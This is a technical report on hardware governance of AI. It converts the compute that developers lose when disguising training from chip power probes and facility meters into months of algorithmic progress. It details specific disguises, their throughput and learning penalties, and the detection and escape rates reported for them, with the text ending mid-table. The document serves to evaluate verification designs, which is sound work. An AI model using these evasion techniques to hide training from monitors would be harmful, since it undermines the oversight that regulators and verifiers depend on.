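# Measuring the cost of hiding AI training as lost compute and months of algorithmic progress

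## What hardware governance does and why its designs need one scale

Hardware governance means steering AI development through the chips that do the computing. It is part of compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. Advanced chips are physical goods with a narrow supply chain, so a government can count them, track their sale and inspect the buildings that house them, which is much harder to do with software. Most proposals target the training of very large models and try to make undeclared training either visible or expensive.

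### Training and the compute it takes

A language model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a single step of this process in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The chips process a large batch of data, calculate the direction in which to adjust each parameter (the gradient), and update the model. A run repeats this step until the money or data runs out or the model stops improving.

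Compute is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100 chip, which many proposals use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Rahman (2026) uses as a benchmark in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. A single H100 running at peak speed would need roughly 670 years to do that, so developers use thousands of chips at once. Meta ran 16,384 H100s over a 54-day period while training Llama 3.1-405B.

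Regulators care about the FLOP count because of scaling laws, the finding that performance on the training objective rises predictably with compute. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* bases much of its case for governing compute on these laws. The count is only a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, but regulators can set a limit on it before anyone builds the model.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round on narrower data that fits the model to a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it scores. Rahman treats pretraining as the stage that needs the most compute and the most communication between chips, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*,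 add that the later stages cope well with slow connections. A rule that limits communication therefore affects pretraining most.

Chips must communicate during training because each chip, or group of chips, handles part of the batch, and all of them must combine their results before the next step can start. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, describe chips alternating about once a second between high-power computing and low-power communication, with the slowest chip holding up every step. On slow links the chips spend most of their time idle. Data centres therefore use connections of 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times faster than a household line, and developers have put their chips in one building. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use.

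That concentration, which made training look governable, is weakening. Newer training methods can cut communication between copies of a model by a factor of up to 500, and developers have already trained several leading models across more than one data centre.

### The designs

Two kinds of rule already exist. The first imposes duties above a FLOP threshold. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶. A US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ from October 2023 until January 2025. The second kind is export controls, which the United States has used since October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Neither kind includes a way to check what a chip does after it is sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out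 that export controls depend on verifying a chip's end use, detecting diversion through third countries and noticing when restricted buyers pool weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so.

The hardware designs are meant to fill that gap. Each has a verifier, which checks whether chips are used as declared, and a possible evader, a developer or state that trains a model in breach of a rule and tries to hide it.

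One proposal limits the bandwidth between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link has enough bandwidth for inference (running a finished model), which sends text to and from users, but not for training gradients. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology, given physical access to the chips.

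A stricter design, the fixed group, lets a chip exchange data only with partners chosen in advance. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor that could enforce this limit. It would sit beside the AI chip and control which other chips it can connect to. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

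Meters and telemetry are used to identify the workload. Telemetry is the stream of readings a chip already produces about its own power, temperature and clock speed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator's own software collects these readings and could forge them or replay old ones. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, and their classifier separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy when the workloads were not disguised. Kimpson and colleagues simulated metering the power supply of a whole facility. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also favour separate hardware for a commercial reason, because tightening security on the AI chip itself may mean delaying or redesigning the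 product.

Compute accounting works more like a financial audit. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier re-runs a sample of the declared jobs, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The verifier has to re-run the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say is difficult.

Requiring owners to register clusters above a set size is the simplest idea on paper. In 2025, Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an international agreement that would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At the $25,000 a chip that Rahman assumes, 16 H100s cost $400,000. The definition of a cluster matters as much as the size threshold. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations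 during an AI pause*, the drafters chose a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second for the rule, hoping to spare ordinary owners while preventing anyone from networking unmonitored clusters to train a dangerous model.

All five remain proposals or laboratory work. Parts such as power meters, chip counters and network switches often exist, but the trustworthy system around them does not. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, report that attested monitoring firmware (chip software that can prove to an outsider that nobody has altered it) still does not exist.

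### Costs in units that do not match

None of these designs would make hidden training impossible. In Rahman's simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments, an evader could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about $31 million of hardware split into clusters below the 16-H100 threshold. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of the facility meter, the most effective disguise went undetected through a day of observation in 13% of runs. Trying to track every chip would also miss some. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scheme under which the United States and China would move nearly all chips into licensed, inspected data centres, and cites its designers' estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be found.

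Hardware governance designs can make AI training harder to hide, and it is useful to know how much harder each one makes it. The published estimates are difficult to compare.

| Obstacle for the evader | Who estimated it | Cost or limit as published |
|---|---|---|
| Power probe on one chip | Gargiulo and Kulp | 28.1% to 69.3% of training throughput lost |
| Power meter on a whole facility | Kimpson and colleagues | 93% to 267% more compute for the same loss, with no throughput lost |
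| Power readings as a cap on total work | Kimpson and colleagues | Hidden work of up to 0.059 to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, depending on what else the verifier can check |
| Registration threshold of 16 H100s | Rahman | $30.7 million of hardware, working at 37% efficiency, for 10²⁵ FLOP |

Throughput here is the amount of training data processed per second. Loss is a model's error on its training task, so a lower loss means a better model. At the two points in the last column, the 69.3% drop in throughput is a larger obstacle than the facility meter's 93% increase in compute. An evader who loses 69.3% of throughput keeps 30.7% and needs about 3.3 times the chip time for the same training, while 93% more compute is 1.93 times. The third row is a ceiling on quantity, not a price, and the dollar figures in the fourth change with chip prices.

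Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* puts one such cost in a better form. For training on separate groups of chips that rarely synchronise, it equates going from one group to eight with a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. Every row that is a cost can be expressed this way, as an evasion multiplier, which is how many times more compute a hidden run needs than an open run to reach the same model quality.

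Even with a multiplier, a government cannot tell what it has gained, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both hardware and algorithms improved. They conclude that it may in some cases be rational for governments to "buy time". If a control's benefit is delay, months are the natural unit for its value.

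A run that loses half its throughput to a disguise needs 2× the compute. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the rate Rahman cites for pretraining, the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 7.6 months. The disguised run's delay equivalent is therefore 7.6 months, because after that time it would need as much compute as an open run needs today. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary on export controls, puts the historical halving time at roughly eight months, which would make the delay equivalent roughly eight months.

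### Who has done this before

Parts of this calculation have already been published, several of them in writing on export controls. Khan estimated in 2020, as cited in the Alignment Forum post *Compute Governance*, that specialised AI chips are up to a thousand times more efficient than ordinary processors, an advantage worth about 20 years of Moore's Law (the steady improvement of chips over time). This converts a multiple into a length of time, using hardware progress instead of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* makes the same conversion using the growth of training runs, and estimates that a national project could manage a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, around two years ahead of schedule. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, multiplies physical compute by algorithmic progress to get "effective" compute, and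 projects that the largest runs could reach a million times GPT-4's effective compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Barnett (2025) argues that algorithmic progress may limit what compute governance can achieve. Others consider only hardware, such as Del Sozzo et al. (2026), who analyse export controls as a gap in chip performance in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

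*Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also designed Plan A, estimates that the United States has five times China's AI compute but expects China to lag by only three to six months through 2028. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, a fivefold gap would be worth about 17.6 months. The group attributes the shorter lag to concentration. It expects a single Chinese project to hold 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company 15% to 20%. That gap of 1.5× to 2× converts to 4.4 to 7.6 months, close to the group's range. The agreement may be luck, since the forecast rests on judgement and also assumes that China steals algorithms and finished models. Still, it suggests converting the compute ratio between the two projects rather than between the two countries.

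The same group has modelled how covert development might go under Plan A. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it calls the result a best guess with substantial uncertainty and reports that team members had different intuitions.

No published work appears to convert the measured compute lost to disguising training into a compute multiplier and divide that by a measured rate of algorithmic progress. The multipliers come from research on power meters and distributed training, and the progress rates come from a separate literature on the history of algorithms. This report combines them, so all the resulting figures in months are its own calculations.

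## Counting lost training as lost compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as a change in effective compute, which is the number of physical operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The training lost by hiding a run has to be measured in effective compute too before it can be converted into months of algorithmic progress.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used an early version of this idea. They trained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and counted the FLOP each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019, the FLOP needed had fallen 44-fold. From 2012 to 2018, they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times, multiplying a 25-fold gain in efficiency by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest runs. The two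 gains multiply because halving the operations an algorithm needs has the same effect as doubling the compute. They considered this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper.

### The evasion multiplier

A disguise has the opposite effect to a better algorithm. As a formula, with C for compute, the evasion multiplier is

m = C(hidden) / C(open), at equal quality

A hidden run with a multiplier of 2 that takes up 10²⁵ FLOP of chip capacity produces the same model as an open run with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

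*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined the matching measure for improvements, compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores better once an improvement is added. If it would have needed an estimated compute C′ to reach that score without the improvement, the gain is C′/C. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those tests was more than 20.

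The evasion multiplier is the inverse of the compute-equivalent gain, calculated for a disguise instead of an improvement. If a disguised run produces a model that an open run could have produced with half the compute, the disguise has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.5 and an evasion multiplier of 2. Both measures compare compute at fixed model quality, so a multiplier can be compared with the rate at which algorithms improve.

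Davidson and colleagues require the first model to be compute-optimal, meaning that C is the least compute needed to reach its performance. Many commercial models are not compute-optimal. The usual rule is to train on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Some developers train a small model for much longer than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. An evader who wants one capable model and has few users has little reason to do that. Using such a commercial run as the baseline would make the evader's multiplier too low, possibly below 1. The open run in the denominator should therefore be the one that reaches the target quality with the least compute.

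Compute in the numerator means the chip capacity a run occupies, measured as the useful work an open run would get from it. Chips perform no operations while they wait, so a hidden run could perform as many useful operations as an open one and still occupy the chips for twice as long. Counting only the operations would give a multiplier of 1 and miss the extra chip time. Low utilisation alone does not count as lost compute, since open runs do not reach a chip's peak speed either. If an open run gets 40% of peak speed out of its chips and a hidden run gets 20%, the multiplier is 2, rather than the 5 that a comparison with peak speed would give.

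The multiplier alone doesn't determine how long training takes. With a multiplier of 2, an evader can use the same chips for twice as long or twice as many chips for the same time. An evader who has a tenth of the chips and needs no disguise has a multiplier of 1 but takes ten times as long. Adding chips can't always shorten training, because some steps have to follow one another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists as a weakness of effective compute that it ignores this difference between serial and parallel computing.

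Spending is a separate measure, since an evader who pays double for smuggled chips spends twice as much for the same compute. Hernandez and Brown report that the FLOP needed to reach one standard of image recognition had fallen 10-fold, while entrants in the DawnBench contest had cut the dollar cost of reaching it 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The drop in dollar cost reflects better algorithms as well as cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of them.

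Chip-hours are a safe measure of compute only when the chips are the same. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared the 2.788 million hours that DeepSeek-V3 took on Nvidia's H800 with the 30.84 million hours that Llama 3.1-405B took on the better H100, and calculated a gain of about 11×. They warned that the difference in chips was one of several confounding factors.

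### Lost throughput

The throughput penalty p is the fraction of useful training work per second that a disguise removes. In each second, the chips do 1 − p of the work they would normally do. The same training therefore takes 1/(1 − p) times as many chip-seconds, which gives

m = 1 / (1 − p)

| Throughput lost | Multiplier | Multiplier if the true loss is 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.5× |
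| 50% | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| 70% | 3.3× | 3.6× |
| 90% | 10× | 12.5× |
| 95% | 20× | 33× |

The multiplier depends on how much throughput remains, so each additional percentage point lost raises it by more as the penalty grows. Going from 30% to 35% lost raises the multiplier from 1.43 to 1.54, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20. An error in measuring the penalty therefore also has a larger effect at high penalties, as the last column shows. The penalties that Gargiulo and Kulp measured with their power probe give multipliers between 1.4× and 3.3×, where such errors have less effect. A claim that a control reduces an evader's throughput by 95% would need a very precise measurement to support the 20× multiplier.

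### Lost learning

A run has a learning penalty when it keeps all its chips busy with training but learns less from each unit of work. For example, when separate groups of chips train at full speed but rarely synchronise, their copies of the model drift apart, and combining them loses some of what each group learned. Timing the run does not detect this penalty, which appears as a higher final loss for the same compute. Converting the higher loss into a multiplier requires a scaling law.

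The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss L to this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it.

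Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For any budget C there is one best way to split it between a larger model and more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues solved for it. Under the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula makes both error terms shrink at the same rate, so the law for well-planned runs simplifies to

L = E + K / C^γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β)

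and K is a constant. The part above the floor, L − E, is the reducible loss. Solving for C gives the compute an open run needs for any loss. If a hidden run and an open run use the same compute and the hidden one ends with a higher loss, the multiplier is

m = (reducible loss of the hidden run / reducible loss of the open run)^(1/γ)

Lost compute is the compute the hidden run used divided by the compute an open run would have needed to reach the same loss. If the disguise raises reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, this ratio is also the factor by which the evader must increase compute to match the loss an open run would have reached with the original amount.

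If γ is 0.15 and a disguise raises reducible loss by 10%, the compute multiplier is 1.1^(1/0.15), or about 1.9×. Small gaps in loss correspond to large gaps in compute because returns to compute diminish quickly. At this exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) uses Hoffmann's rounded constants to give the compute needed to reach a loss L as 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5. By that formula, an open run needs about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.00 and 6.0 × 10²² FLOP to reach 2.03. A hidden run that used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and stopped at 2.03 would have a multiplier of 1.8.

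### How much the answer depends on the fit

The constants in that calculation are disputed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure, fitted the formula again, and got significantly different constants from Hoffmann's. One of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer. The early stop also explained why the original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

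The new fit changes the inversion by raising the compute exponent γ from 0.155 to 0.178 and the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82. Neither paper states γ, but it follows from the constants. Gundlach and colleagues got a much lower exponent, 0.093, in their own experiments on models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They cite Porian and colleagues, who found 0.092 to 0.106, and point out that Hoffmann's team used different data and a different tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens).

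| Source of the exponent | γ | Multiplier for 10% more reducible loss | Multiplier for 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 0.15 | 1.9× | 3.4× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | 1.9× | 3.2× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 2.8× | 7.1× |

With a lower exponent, extra compute yields less improvement, so making up a given gap takes more compute. The re-estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues changes the multiplier only modestly. Their standard errors on α and β, if independent, would put the 10% multiplier between about 1.67 and 1.75. The difference between their exponent and Gundlach's has a much larger effect.

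The floor can matter as much as the exponent. Experimenters observe total loss and have to subtract the floor, E, to get the reducible part. In the earlier example, with losses of 2.00 and 2.03, Hoffmann's floor gives the hidden run 10% more reducible loss and a multiplier of 1.8. With the floor from Besiroglu and colleagues, the same gap of 0.03 is 16% of a smaller reducible loss and the multiplier is 2.3, even though their exponent alone would have lowered it. Their standard error on the floor is also 0.03, as large as the gap. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates of the floor from 1.68 to 2.01 across datasets, so a floor fitted on one dataset should not be used to convert a loss gap measured on another into compute.

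Rounding can also produce a false penalty. Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, as Hoffmann's paper did, shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. With Hoffmann's constants, that is about 7% of reducible loss, which converts to a compute multiplier of over 1.5. The error mostly cancels when the same constants predict both runs, but not when someone compares a measured hidden loss with a predicted open one.

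All of these fits come from models much smaller than those that worry regulators. Under the 20-token rule, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model of about 290 billion parameters, around 18 times the largest in Hoffmann's experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original methods against a range of perturbations and found the advice on splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens robust. This finding may not extend to the conversion from loss to compute, because the advice depends on the ratio of α to β and the conversion depends on their size. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) adds that researchers conventionally start their search for the constants from entirely heuristic values.

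Experimenters can avoid most of this by training the open run at several budgets and finding which one matches the hidden run's loss. Gundlach and colleagues used this kind of matching in small-scale comparisons of training methods, counting the compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. Matching takes a lot of compute for large models, but it doesn't require a floor or an exponent. It still uses loss to measure quality, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks.

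### A model of the wrong size

Even when nobody is hiding anything, a run can also waste compute by training a model that is too large or too small for its budget. Before 2022, developers followed recommendations from scaling research to make models 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more text for every tenfold increase in compute. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

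Under the fitted law with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a well-sized model would have reached Gopher's loss with half the compute, a multiplier of 2.0. With Hoffmann's constants, the multiplier is 3.1. Both fall within the 2× to 4× range that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives for switching to the new rule at the scale of the largest models of the time. Hernandez and Brown saw a similar effect in image recognition, where resizing one classifier to suit its target accuracy made it 2.1 times more efficient.

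An evader is more likely to train a model that is too small. Parameters have to fit in the memory of chips that can exchange data quickly, so a rule that keeps groups of fast-linked chips small could limit the model's size. The evader can compensate by training on more text, up to a point. The following figures use the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues and compare the size-limited model with the one an open developer would choose for the same target loss.

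| Size of the hidden model relative to the open one | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One half | 1.3× |
| One quarter | 4.5× |
| One fifth | 14× |
| One seventh or less | No amount of compute is enough |

The quarter-size model would need about 18 times as much text as the open one, and that much text may not exist. At one seventh the size, the error from the model's small size is larger than the open run's entire reducible loss, so further training cannot close the gap. In their formal treatment of this case, Gundlach and colleagues note that compute-equivalent gain may be undefined where a method's performance levels off. With Hoffmann's constants the cap is less severe. The quarter-size model has a multiplier of 2.9, and catching up becomes impossible at about a tenth of the size. In either case, the multiplier for a cap on model size depends on how good a model the evader wants, so a cap that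 barely affects a modest target can make an ambitious one unreachable.

### Combining penalties

Throughput and learning penalties multiply because the chip-time a run needs is the amount of training work divided by the work done per second. A learning penalty increases the work needed, and a throughput penalty slows it down. If a disguise halves throughput and multiplies the work needed by 1.9, the run needs 1.9/(1 − 0.5) = 3.8 times as much chip-time. This is exact as long as both measurements come from the same set-up.

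Two throughput penalties may not multiply, because the delays can overlap. Suppose one disguise alone cuts throughput by 30% and another alone cuts it by 50%, which are slowdowns of 1.43× and 2×. If the second slows down everything, including the delay from the first, the slowdowns multiply to 2.9×. If each adds a separate fixed wait to every training step, the total is 1 + 0.43 + 1, or 2.4×. If the two waits can happen at the same time, only the longer one counts, and the slowdown is 2×. Which case applies can't be determined from the individual penalties, so the disguises have to be measured together.

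Evidence from ordinary training methods also suggests caution about multiplying. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain of individual improvements, such as better ways of normalising the numbers inside a model, and multiplied them to predict a combined gain of 21.7×. Training with all of them together gave 7.9×. For four improvements to the transformer, the design behind current language models, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. They suggest that removing one component from a design built around it does more harm than the component's own contribution would justify. Disguises could behave differently from improvements, but experimenters usually test them one at a time too, by adding each to an otherwise normal run.

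Two penalties together can also be larger than their product. The quarter-size model has a compute multiplier of 4.5, and a disguise that raises both error terms by 10% has a multiplier of 1.7 on its own. Multiplying them gives 7.6×, but solving the scaling law with both in place gives about 36×, because the capped model had little room left for improvement and the disguise uses up almost half of it. This follows from the formula and nobody has tested it, but it means that multiplying separate penalties does not reliably give an upper limit on the combined penalty.

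### When only some phases pay

A control or a disguise may affect only part of training, as limits on bandwidth mostly affect pretraining. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each phase's share of the open run's compute, adding up to 1, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the phase multipliers. Each phase of the hidden run uses its open-run compute times its multiplier. Adding up the phases and dividing by the open run's total gives a weighted average:

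m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Suppose a disguise triples the compute needed for pretraining and changes nothing else. The overall multiplier is 2.8 if pretraining takes 90% of the open run's compute, and 2.0 if it takes half. The weights must be each stage's share of the open run's compute. In the second case, pretraining takes 75% of the hidden run's compute because the disguise tripled pretraining compute, and using that share would wrongly give 2.5.

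These shares are assumptions. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, so the pretraining multiplier would have almost entirely determined the result. Their figure predates reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning.

The weighted average assumes that an evader keeps the same mix of phases as an open developer. An evader who needs extra compute to hide pretraining could do less of it and make up the difference in a phase that needs no extra compute, which would bring the true multiplier below the average. Some substitution seems possible. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although it made the models much more expensive to run. A published multiplier for pretraining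 alone may therefore overstate how much extra compute a hidden developer would need for an equally capable system.

Calculating the evasion multiplier for reinforcement learning requires a different measure of quality, because there is generally no next-word prediction loss to compare. There is only a score, and scores do not rise smoothly with compute. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a game where reaching a score of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, while going on to 15 or 20 takes little more. It replaces the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that would train a model of any size in the same family to that score. Dividing the hidden run's compute by its model's intrinsic performance gives the evasion multiplier. Intrinsic performance cannot predict what score a larger budget would reach, so *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement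 Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a rating similar to the one for chess players to predict that. The multiplier requires only an open run that reaches the same score, so it does not need this prediction.

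## What it costs to hide training inside a monitored data centre

A data centre that runs declared inference is an obvious place to hide a training run, because the chips and the power supply are already there. A verifier can try to recognise training from the way the chips behave, which forces the evader to spend compute on disguising the run. The verifier can also try to account for nearly all the work the chips do, which limits how much hidden work fits in the rest.

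### A probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe to an H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. The traces came from 25 non-AI workloads and from seventeen openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. Gargiulo and Kulp then ran four disguises on all seventeen models and recorded another 680 traces.

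The detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It decides whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training. The clearest sign of training is that the chip's power draw is quieter while it updates the model's parameters than during the computation before and after.

All four disguises slow training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown in training tokens per second, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, and published figures for four of the seventeen models. The table converts these into multipliers with m = 1/(1 − p). The detection rates are for a detector trained on the other three disguises but not on the one under test, a situation similar to that of a verifier facing a new disguise.

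| Disguise | Throughput lost | Multiplier from throughput alone | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the model update | 28.1% to 55.8% | 1.4× to 2.3× | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 39.1% to 41.7% | 1.6× to 1.7× | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48.1% to 56.2% | 1.9× to 2.3× | 99% to 100% |
| Mixing light fine-tuning with inference | 33.8% to 69.3% | 1.5× to 3.3× | 48% to 88% |

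The detection rates are 95% intervals across all seventeen models, so they can't be paired with the costs for any one model. The 33.8% and the 48% may come from different models.

Two of the disguises reduced throughput less on larger models. Breaking up the update reduced it by 55.8% on a 4-billion-parameter model and by 28.1% on the largest of the four models, which has 21 billion parameters. Light fine-tuning reduced it by 69.3% and 33.8% on the same two models. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest also has a different design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Still, the models that worry regulators are much larger than any of these, so the low end of each range may be the better guide.

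The 3.3× multiplier for light fine-tuning is also incomplete. This disguise uses LoRA, which adjusts a small set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but tokens per second counts a token of LoRA training as equal to a token of full training. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that LoRA constrains what the model can learn, but they did not measure the effect. If the model learned half as much from each token, the multiplier would be 6.5×. The other three disguises keep full fine-tuning, so tokens per second probably captures most of their cost.

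The detection rates depend on whether the detector was trained on disguised runs. A version that had seen no disguises caught the slowed chip in 74% to 92% of traces and the light fine-tuning in 30% to 74%. Training on other disguises raised detection to 100% for the slowed chip and 48% to 88% for the light fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during a model update, which raised detection of light fine-tuning to between 98% and 100%. They set the rule's threshold so that it produced no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did produce some when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

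### A meter on the whole building

A facility meter is easier to install than a probe on every chip, but it measures only the building's total power. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five-minute stretches of power readings from a facility where one main job took 90% of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either training or inference. Their detector looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training and follows it as it drifts, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They set it to give a false alarm in 1% of the stretches where the main job was inference.

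They tried eight disguises at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95% of the disguised stretches at 43 of those settings. They timed four of the eight on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and reported the extra time per token as a percentage. If c is the extra time as a fraction of the original, the time multiplier is m = 1 + c, so 159% extra time gives a multiplier of about 2.6×.

Disguising training by leaving the chips idle at irregular times increased the compute needed by 159%. This hid 88% of stretches from older detectors that look for a fixed rhythm, but only 24% from the new one. A stronger setting increased the compute needed by 375%, to 4.8× the original amount, but hid only 12%.

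Only one disguise hid most stretches from the new detector. It changes how a training run divides its work into steps. The chips stay busy, so throughput doesn't fall, but the model learns less from the same text. Kimpson and colleagues tested two versions, which hid 55% and 73% of the stretches.

The experiment on the learning penalty used a language model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens of educational web text with a single A100. Each schedule was run three times with different random seeds. The penalty compares the tokens used in each disguised run with the number an open run would need to reach the same final loss. The version that hid 73% of stretches needed 93% more compute than an open run (±6 points), so it learned as much from its 400 million tokens as an open run learns from about 207 million. The version that hid 55% needed 267% more (±33 points), which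 makes it equivalent to an open run on about 109 million tokens. Comparing runs at equal loss avoids the disputed scaling-law constants.

An evader would adjust the training settings to suit the disguise. Kimpson and colleagues tried six other sets of settings for the version with the smaller penalty and allowed the open run the same changes. With the best settings for each run, the penalty fell from 93% to 81%, a multiplier of 1.8×. They did not retune the version with the larger penalty, so its 3.7× multiplier may be too high.

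Real training lasts much longer than five minutes, so they simulated 200 runs of each version, each a day long, and combined the evidence from successive stretches, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

| Time watched | Runs caught, 3.7× version | Runs caught, 1.9× version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

The version that loses less compute went undetected for a full day in 26 of 200 runs (13%). In 25 of those, evidence was not accumulating, so the test would never have caught them. Five-minute stretches of a run are not independent, because a run that is hard to detect at one point is usually still hard to detect twelve hours later. If they were independent, a detector that caught even a quarter of the stretches would catch almost every run within hours.

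The 13% is also an average over randomly drawn simulated runs, some of which were much easier to catch than others. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows how the detector works. Such an operator might do better than a random draw, so their escape rate could be higher than 13%.

### The cheapest disguise that works

An evader will choose the disguise that wastes the least compute and still works. The penalty a monitoring design imposes is therefore the compute multiplier of the least wasteful disguise that gets past it at a stated detection rate. A disguise that the verifier nearly always catches doesn't count, however little compute it wastes.

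This rules out the low end of Gargiulo and Kulp's published range. The disguise that lost 28.1% of compute, a 1.4× overhead, failed every time, even against the detector that had never seen a disguise. Treating 1.4× as the overhead of evading the probe would therefore make the design look weaker than the evidence shows.

| Design and detector | Cheapest tested disguise with a real chance | Chance of escape |
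|---|---|---|
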